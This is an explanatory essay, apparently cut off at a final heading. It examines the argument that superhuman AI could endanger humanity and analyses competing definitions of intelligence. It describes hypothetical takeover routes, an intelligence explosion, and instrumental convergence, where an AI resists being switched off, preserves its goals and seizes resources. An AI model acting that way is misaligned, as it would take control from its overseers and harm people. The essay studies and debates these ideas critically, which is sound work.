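# Intelligence as the central variable in arguments about AI risk, and the people who make those arguments

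## The argument that greater intelligence means greater danger

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous simply by becoming intelligent enough. They reason that people run the planet because people are cleverer than everything else on it. Machines cleverer than people would end up running it instead, and people might not survive if those machines had no use for them.

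In late 2026 the best AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish, without help, software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They still fail at many paid jobs that a competent freelancer completes.

### A short history

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had outlined the worry by 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes his guess that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

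In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described the mechanism that later writers took up. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

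Most of what later writers fear is in that proviso, but Good's paper is not a warning. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", then presents a theory of how brains work, because Good thought the machine's builders would need one. Good also guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's systems.

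Nearly fifty years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote a book about the problem. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines its subject as an intellect that far outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest", whatever it is made of and whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom took Good's intelligence explosion seriously and asked whether engineers could choose starting conditions that would let people survive it.

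Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and Soares is its president. According to *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. On the book's website, under *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they distinguish superhuman from superintelligent AI. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual people at solving problems and working out what is true. Superintelligent AI is so far ahead that even organised groups of people cannot compete with it in any domain of practical importance. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would probably be enough to cause human extinction, so in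 their view the danger starts well before AI meets Bostrom's definition.

### The five premises

Authors divide the argument up in different ways, but in its standard form it comes to this:

1. General intelligence is a real property that comes in degrees.
2. Machines can have far more of it than humans.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power over outcomes.
4. The gap between machines and humans could open faster than people can respond.
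5. The machines' aims may conflict with ours.

If all five premises hold and somebody builds such a machine, humanity could face a much more powerful opponent with little time to respond. Nearly every premise is a matter of degree (how much more intelligence, how much more power, how fast), so two people can accept all five and still disagree widely about how frightened to be.

"General intelligence" in premise 1 means ability that helps across many different kinds of problem, rather than skill at one. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go in 2016, used methods that also produced record-breaking chess and excellent play at Atari video games. Neither system could drive to the shop for milk. Yudkowsky and Soares use these cases in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*,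 another page of the book's website, to show that generality comes in degrees, and they admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. They also grant, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, that intelligence is not one quantity on one scale. They still maintain that a large gap separates humans from chimpanzees, whatever the right account of it is, and that a similar gap could separate machines from humans. Competing definitions of intelligence differ in how much importance they give that gap.

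The evidence for premise 2 comes partly from hardware and partly from games. MIRI's *The Problem*, which sets out the institute's whole case, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, went from no knowledge of Go to better than any human player in three days, without seeing any human games. MIRI infers that machines will not stop for long near the level of the best human scientists, since they have not stopped near the best human level in anything else. Go is a weak guide to engineering or politics, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics is a better guide, and machines have now done mathematics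 that the best specialists could not. But a computer can check a proof, and much of what matters in the world can't be checked that way.

Authors usually support premise 3 by comparing humans with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that humanity's fate would similarly come to depend on the actions of superintelligent machines. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction that draws on Bostrom's book, uses lions instead. Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, observing that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

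A second supporting argument uses chess to answer the objection that a new AI system would start out owning nothing. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could start without a rook and still beat most players. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* that a large enough mental advantage makes up for a material disadvantage, and that the larger the mental advantage, the more pieces the stronger player can give away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom MIRI quotes, asks people to picture the world as a bigger chessboard on which machines make the better moves. The analogy somewhat overstates the support for the premise, because both chess players can see everything on the board and their pieces always move as directed.

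MIRI also offers a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do by describing a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than people. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI acknowledges that they would not necessarily develop two hundred years' worth of technology in that week, because experiments take time however fast the scientists think. It replies that good thinkers find ways to need fewer experiments. The difficulty is knowing how many fewer, and the thought experiment includes no estimate.

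Premise 4 is Good's intelligence explosion again, which Alexander illustrates with numbers. In his example, an AI system's first breakthrough in AI research takes nine days, and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. The waits are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.29 days and so on, an endless series with a finite sum of 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days. If the system started on New Year's Day, an observer would notice nothing very odd for most of January, yet it would make an unlimited number of breakthroughs by the end of March unless it met a physical limit first, as Alexander says it must.

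The calculation depends on that tenth staying constant. If each breakthrough is sufficiently harder to find than the last, the added speed only maintains the same pace, and there is no intelligence explosion. The wider argument could survive this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes two ways machines might take over. One is rapid, through exceptional abilities or self-improvement. The other is gradual, as AI systems use their greater intelligence to keep winning a larger share of money and influence. The gradual route remains without premise 4, but people would be in a much better position because they would have years to see what was happening and correct it.

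Premise 5 rests on three ideas that a newcomer will meet constantly.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend. MIRI expects it because developers build a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. The network may therefore end up pursuing something that merely correlated with good scores. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served this purpose well until people invented junk food.

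In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so an excellent planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, answers the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and do it. The thesis is only about what is possible and doesn't include an estimate of how likely a real system is to have such a goal.

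Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to count grains of sand has no feelings about people, but it cannot count if they switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to take materials that people need.

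The argument doesn't require the machine to hate people. In a passage headed "Indifference, Not Malice", the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, argued that human survival takes scarce resources and that a machine might have other uses for them. This assumes that the machine pursues its goal single-mindedly. Grace points out that a system could reliably tidy a house without looking for every conceivable way to make it tidier, such as building a mining empire. Such a system might have slightly wrong aims without doing anyone much harm.

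### Who the researchers are

The researchers who make this argument fall into three groups, with considerable movement between them. The early writers gathered around MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and developed most of the vocabulary when existing AI posed little threat. As late as 2016, Alexander wrote that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading test.

Academic computer scientists brought a different kind of authority to the argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the neural network research behind current AI systems, and Russell wrote the most widely used textbook in the field. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Russell told the US Senate the same year that the risks of AI with general human abilities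 included human extinction.

The remaining group works at the companies that build the systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in an interview that between 2025 and 2028 AI could reach a danger level that Anthropic associates with systems able to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a team for controlling superintelligence and said it had no solution. It disbanded the team ten months later. Company executives and academics had by then signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

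The researchers disagree about how large the risk is. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon. Hinton has suggested 10 per cent within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50 per cent. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's team, was perhaps the most candid about his uncertainty, giving a range of 10 to 90 per cent. These figures reflect how convincing each person finds the premises and are not derived from data.

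They also disagree about what to do. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, while Bostrom, whose book did much to spread the alarm, now leans against one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom still believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he disagrees with them about what people stand to lose by waiting.

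Some critics of the argument dispute its premises. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, challenges premise 1 by denying that general intelligence is a unified thing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, disputes premise 5, as she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Other critics focus on the money, motives and influence of the people who make the argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who invest in AI companies.

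## What "intelligence" is taken to mean

Premises 1, 2 and 3 all use the word "intelligence", and the argument works only if the word means the same thing in each. Experts have never agreed on a definition. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman reported that two dozen prominent psychologists had all given somewhat different definitions, as the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

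Four definitions matter most for arguments about AI: general ability as mental tests measure it, success at achieving goals, skill at prediction and steering, and efficiency at learning. A machine can count as intelligent under one definition and not under another, as the chess computer Deep Blue does.

### Scores on mental tests

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Somebody with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at mentally rotating shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the name g, for general intelligence, to the statistical factor that summarises these correlations. Psychologists can estimate a person's g from a varied set of test scores, and an IQ test is a convenient way to do it.

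In this sense, intelligence describes how people differ. Test makers set the average IQ at 100, and in the United States they usually set the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) at 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve all the way up, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 10,000, which people sometimes predict for future AI, would be 660 standard deviations above the average, a score that has no meaning in any existing population.

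The tests also contain only tasks that people can do. Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and throwing would probably correlate too, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness from them, but even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. Similarly, a high g means doing well at a range of human tasks compared with other humans. Deep Blue has no g because it can't take the tests. The definition doesn't include goals or power.

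### Success across environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed dozens of existing definitions and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

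Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is just a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and produces its next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
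- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine" (in effect, a chosen programming language).
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
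- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of being intelligent. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to base intelligence on performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

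Deep Blue does very badly by this measure. It is superb at chess but scores almost nothing elsewhere, so its total is lower than that of a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Nobody knows how well a human would do. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human sense organs. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an estimate that could serve as a practical test.

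A small example shows how much the weights matter. Two agents, A and B, face only three environments: a puzzle, a card game and a negotiation. The shortest programs for these are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
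| Puzzle | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Negotiation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent. With the weights reversed, the same agents score about 0.26 and 0.525, so B is more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the reference machine, but they thought the choice hardly mattered. A short translator program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines can add no more than the translator's length to the complexity of anything. But each extra bit of complexity halves a weight, so a translator of twenty bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the example, a shift of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking.

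In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) criticised the intelligence measure that Hutter had developed with Legg. They proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores close to the maximum. Even doing nothing scores this well if the machine puts almost all the weight on an environment that gives normal rewards until the agent does something, and none afterwards. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, can score almost zero. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

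Leike and Hutter call contrived reference machines like these unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify the natural ones by how easily machines simulate one another, but his equations had no solution.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as a rival in every environment and better in at least one, so this test cannot replace the weights. For any way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternatives. Any useful comparison has to cover a shorter list of environments, and somebody has to choose the list. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does so with the words "domains of interest".

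This does only limited damage to the argument about AI risk, which needs machines that outperform people at things that matter on Earth, such as science, trade, persuasion and war, but doesn't need a ranking over every possible universe. A machine that was ahead in all of those areas would be ahead however they were weighted. The weights matter in comparing A and B only because each is better at something. But limiting the comparison to these areas also makes knowledge about Earth more valuable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents which start with much of that knowledge do better on Earth than AIXI would, and that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car AIXI was driving.

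### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on their book's website, they compare it to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. They say intelligence does two things. It predicts, which means correctly expecting what will happen, and it steers, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. The stock market does a narrow kind of prediction, and Deep Blue did a narrow kind of steering.

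Prediction can be scored almost objectively, but the scoring rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80 per cent. If the score is the probability given to whatever happens, an honest forecast scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while claiming to be certain of rain scores 0.8. Using the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity. AI developers train language models to predict text with the same logarithmic rule.

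Steering has no such score until somebody specifies the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Alice likes pepperoni on pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. Anyone who sees Alice with a pineapple pizza needs to know her tastes before concluding that she ordered badly. Excellent predictors will end up expecting much the same things, but two generals who are both excellent at steering may be trying to destroy each other. Premise 5 relies on this difference. Training that makes a system's predictions more accurate does not automatically make it aim at what people want.

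*iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of the book, accepts the division and draws a more hopeful conclusion from it, that developers could make AI systems much better at predicting without making them want much else. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that prediction can be separated from wanting so easily, because good prediction takes work. A system trying to discover a law of physics may have to design an experiment, find out halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plans. They are probably right about questions that require new experiments. They are less clearly right about the many questions that existing data could answer, though even there a system has to choose what to think about next.

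### Efficiency at learning

Chollet wanted a definition that developers could not satisfy just by building a machine for the test. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows, and what it then experiences, into skill at tasks that are new to it. His full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to the tasks that people value more. Leaving those weights aside, each task contributes roughly

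skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final task differs from what the system could have solved by fitting its training. If two systems reach the same skill at a task equally new to both, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience, it gets half as much credit.

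Chollet attributes almost no intelligence to Deep Blue. Its engineers worked out how to play chess and wrote the result into the machine, so he attributes the intelligence to them. Unlimited training data can also produce skill without much intelligence. A program that has seen nearly every situation in a video game can play superbly by looking up the closest match, but it will fail when the game changes.

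Chollet's definition works well for designing tests but fits premise 3 rather poorly. Current AI systems train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which counts against them in his formula however capable they become. People facing a hostile machine would care how skilled it was, not how much data it had needed. Efficiency would still matter in situations with no data to learn from, and seizing control of a planet is arguably one of them, since no machine has any experience of it.

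In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a ball that is nearly round can be improved only marginally. Such a bound plausibly exists, since no learner can get more out of its data than the data contain. On Towell's reading, Chollet also believes that humans are already close to the bound. That is a much stronger claim, and in 2019 Chollet had written that there was no a priori reason to think human efficiency was the upper limit.

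Towell replies that a learner can be close to optimal only for a particular range of problems. In an example from Chollet's 2019 paper, people are very good at finding a short route that visits a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Evolution gave humans many reasons to save steps but no reason to look for long routes.

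The ratio also leaves out speed, memory and perfect recall, which are the most obvious advantages of machines. Chollet says people can mostly get these from external tools. Towell objects that someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and still be unable to think about more than a few of them at once. Even if Chollet is right that learning efficiency has a limit, that limit would not by itself restrict what a machine could do.

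### Is premise 3 true by definition?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then the most intelligent people alive should be the leaders of the largest countries, and Stalin must have been one of the most intelligent people in history. Hardly anyone believes this, even about leaders they admire. The definition makes intelligence another word for power, so premise 3, which was supposed to connect the two, becomes the claim that power brings power.

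The natural response is to define intelligence more narrowly, for example as the ability to handle abstract concepts or score well on mental tests. Premise 3 is then an empirical claim that might be false. It needs evidence that people or machines with more of this ability get more of what they want, and it is far from obvious that presidents and dictators would score highest.

An argument can legitimately use either meaning, but not both. The evidence for premise 2 consists largely of games, theorems and the speed of computer chips, all of which concern solving problems. If "intelligence" in premise 3 means success at achieving goals, the argument assumes that machines that are better at solving problems will also achieve their goals, which nobody has shown.

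In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, XiXiDu complains that the word "intelligence" often explains nothing. XiXiDu takes the prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world, and finds that it stays the same when the words about intelligence are deleted or "intelligence" is replaced with "magic". One commenter replies that "The cheetah won because it was fast" is informative, because the cheetah might have won by having a head start or by racing against animals that weren't trying. "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" similarly rules out larger armies, better weapons and luck.

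The commenter has the stronger argument. A word can explain something without describing the mechanism, just as "fast" can be an explanation without any mention of muscles. But the explanation is only as good as the comparison behind it, so someone has to check the size of the armies.

Legg and Hutter's formula builds that comparison in, so it avoids the objection about rulers better than their one-sentence definition does. The formula treats an agent only as a rule for choosing actions, so Stalin's secret police would be part of the environment. It would compare Stalin and a rival in the same position, with the same police, and then in a vast number of other positions. Stalin's actual success in one of those positions would add very little to his score.

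The formula also counts expected success, not luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note for twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player would say yes and die, while a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live.

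If intelligence is average success over a huge range of environments, a high score no longer guarantees success in the environment people live in, so premise 3 needs evidence again.

### Holding resources fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Magnus Carlsen playing without a rook suggests another way to separate intelligence from power. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use it to illustrate one meaning of being smarter at chess. An observer can give both players equal pieces and see who wins, or remove pieces from the stronger player until the two are evenly matched. The number of pieces removed roughly measures the difference in skill. These tests are not circular, because the player with more pieces starts with more power and may still be the worse player.

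The same test would address the example of Stalin. It compares what he achieved with what another person would have achieved from the same starting position, and his career alone doesn't provide that comparison.

Historians can't repeat the experiment as chess players can. Another commenter on XiXiDu's post imagines an observer who concludes that a general is a genius because he has won four evenly matched battles in a row. One general in sixteen would do this by luck alone. If half of all generals were good enough to win every such battle, the probability that this one is a genius would be 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If only one in a hundred were that good, it would be about 14 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how common the observer already believed such generals to be.

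Yudkowsky and Soares also propose a test that doesn't depend on winning. They call Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which Alice's choices fall short. When Carlsen makes a move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should look for what they have missed. Carlsen passes this test against nearly everyone and still loses to Stockfish, a modern chess program, so the test distinguishes intelligence from success. The test is harder to apply outside games, where people may still disagree years later about whether a ruler's strange decision was a brilliant plan or a mistake.

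It is also unclear what counts as a resource. An army clearly does, but charm, ambition and a reputation for keeping promises are harder to classify, and a definition that counts all of them as intelligence ends up meaning "whatever makes people win". The problem is worse for machines, because computing power looks like a resource that companies buy, yet an AI system with more of it often gives better answers. Comparing only systems with the same number of chips excludes one of the main ways in which machines are supposed to become more intelligent than people, but if the number can differ, part of what looks like intelligence is the result of spending more money on chips.

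A defender of premise 3 can accept some vagueness here and claim only that a system that predicts and solves problems better than people do, over many domains, will achieve more than people would from the same position. This claim is no longer true by definition, and it is very likely true to some extent. But it is not enough for the argument about catastrophe, because a new AI system would not start from the same position as the governments and companies it might have to defeat.

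Intelligence can overcome a larger disadvantage in some games than in others. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. A child who notices this will do as well as any possible superintelligence. The returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent can achieve with each increase in cognitive ability, all else being equal, are large in chess but fall to zero almost at once in the coin game. Running a laboratory, a company or a war involves some problems where more intelligence helps a lot and others where it soon stops helping.

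## Whether intelligence is one quantity

Writers on AI risk often treat intelligence as a quantity, so that a machine could have twice or a thousand times as much of it as a person. Critics have objected to this for years. One is the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, whose talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) takes its title from Bostrom's book. He complains that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning like a human, skill at designing AI, insight into people's behaviour, proficiency with language or a talent for correct predictions, depending on the context. He argues that since nobody can define it except by pointing at people, nobody knows whether it can keep increasing. He also suggests that human intelligence could be a compromise between competing demands, and that a much cleverer being might be too depressed to do anything.

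Mike Brock renewed the complaint in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (December 2026). Brock says nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, comes in amounts. Brock also quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as the tests measure it, is the capacity to do well in an intelligence test.

Saying that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler requires only a ranking, like the order in which runners finish a race, which shows who was faster but not by how much. To say that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as Einstein, we would also need a unit of intelligence, and no accepted unit exists. Defenders of the concept have a good case for rough rankings but hardly any case for units.

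### Strength and intelligence

Scott Alexander defended rough rankings of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The charge of Platonism is that people who expect an intelligence explosion must believe in a pure essence of intelligence. Alexander replied that they need only an ordinary concept, and that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. He was still defending the wider argument about AI risk in October 2026, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker answered in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* the next month.

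Nobody calls strength mystical just because it leaves some comparisons unsettled. Saying that Mike Tyson, the former heavyweight boxing champion, is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and squeezing a grip meter. Each of these claims breaks down into further claims about particular tests on particular days, but nobody bothers to list them because they are almost always all true or all false. If Tyson is compared with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more and box worse, the tests may give different winners, and then there is no objective answer about who is stronger. People would have good reason to drop the word if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight.

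Alexander treats intelligence the same way. Einstein would beat a toddler at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how machines work, but there may be no winner between Einstein and Beethoven.

The analogy depends on how high the correlations are. On the SAT, an American university entrance test, verbal and mathematical scores correlate at 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. If the scores follow bell curves, then in a random pair of students, the one with the better verbal score also has the better mathematical score about 76 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for grip strength in the two hands is about 77 per cent.

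The SAT is a favourable case for treating intelligence as one quantity, because both halves are written exams and good schooling or exam technique helps with both. Alexander acknowledges this and adds causes that would affect more than exams: childhood nutrition, lead exposure, ageing, genes, and the insulation around nerve fibres. Brain size also plays a part, but among people it correlates with intelligence at only about 0.2.

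Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, once scored 135 on an IQ test, which puts him in the top one per cent. Alexander thinks people are right to find this score both remarkably high for someone selected only for chess and low for the best chess player on Earth, since some professors at an ordinary university would probably score higher.

Alexander then argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to have an essence. His analogy is a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger, so there could be a "strength explosion" without any essence of strength. People have already used their intelligence to increase it, by inventing writing and by adding iodine to iodine-deficient diets. A machine better than people at designing computer chips could do something similar. He claims only that the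 idea is coherent, and leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

The example of the box also suggests that the feedback loop needs little generality, since the only ability it requires is opening lids. In the same way, an AI system that was good only at AI research could make its successors better at AI research. Generality matters for the consequences, because people would have little to fear from machines that improved only at designing chips, but a lot to fear if the same improvements made them better at persuasion, strategy and biology. The argument for danger therefore depends on the correlations between abilities holding among machines, and Alexander's figures all come from people.

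### The bitter lesson

For machines, Alexander relies mostly on the history of AI. He recalls that sophisticated researchers in the 2000s and 2010s mocked the idea that a lump of "intelligence" could solve problems nobody had worked out how to solve. To them, this was like thinking a car was made of horsepower and didn't need pistons. They expected linguists to supply the rules of language and neuroscientists to supply the workings of vision. OpenAI instead succeeded by training larger and larger networks on more and more text.

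The computer scientist Richard Sutton had already described the pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which finds that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since abandoned that approach for neural networks with very few built-in assumptions.

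According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, which is why researchers keep adding it. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning are the methods that can use almost any amount of it. Frederick Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

Alexander infers a little too much from this. A general method for building AI systems need not produce a general AI system, and Deep Blue could still only play chess. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson and still want specialised systems. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of biology to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but they also expect the system to do better if it concentrates on proteins. Sutton himself tells researchers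 to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, and that advice fits poorly with the view that minds contain a single quantity.

Language models are much better evidence for Alexander's view than chess programs are. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT, although nobody had built in separate expertise for each. A general method produced a system that improved at many things at once.

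### One architecture or many

People's abilities may correlate partly because people have nearly the same basic faculties. Almost everyone has a long-term memory, a language, control over their limbs and some capacity to pursue a goal, and most people can see. AI systems can lack any of these, so it may be pointless to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

One critic made this reply to Alexander in 2023 by inventing a "football quotient". Adding up someone's scores for dribbling, shooting and so on would give a good idea of how well they play football, and probably some idea of how well they would play basketball. If GPT-4 and a trained monkey took the test, GPT-4 would do very well on a written paper about football but score nothing on the pitch, while the monkey would certainly fail the paper but might do tolerably on the pitch.

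Besides lacking a body, GPT-4 had no lasting memory, so although it might pass a bar exam, it could not represent a client through a series of meetings. Voyager, a program that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, learned to mine diamonds but could not build a house because it could barely see. The critic concluded that anyone who wanted AI with memory, vision or agency should think about several abilities rather than one quotient.

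By late 2026 these gaps are much smaller. Leading models take in images as well as text and can carry out long software jobs on their own, and the products that use them can keep notes between conversations. Physical skill has lagged behind, so playing football would still be hard for them.

The critic was right that these abilities could come separately. Making a text-only model larger did not enable it to process images, so engineers had to add that ability. But this should not much reassure anyone worried about powerful AI, because companies have a strong incentive to add the missing abilities. Customers will pay more for an assistant that can see, remember and act than for one that can only write. If engineers keep building the same set of abilities into one system, those abilities will occur together in machines whether or not there is a deeper connection between them.

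Machines may also have their own equivalent of whatever causes g. Neurons follow much the same design throughout any one brain, so a person whose neurons work slightly better than average may be slightly better at many things. That could be why g correlates even with reaction speed. More computing power and training data might likewise make an AI system better at many things, and statistical studies of AI test scores can check whether systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

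### Strange intelligence

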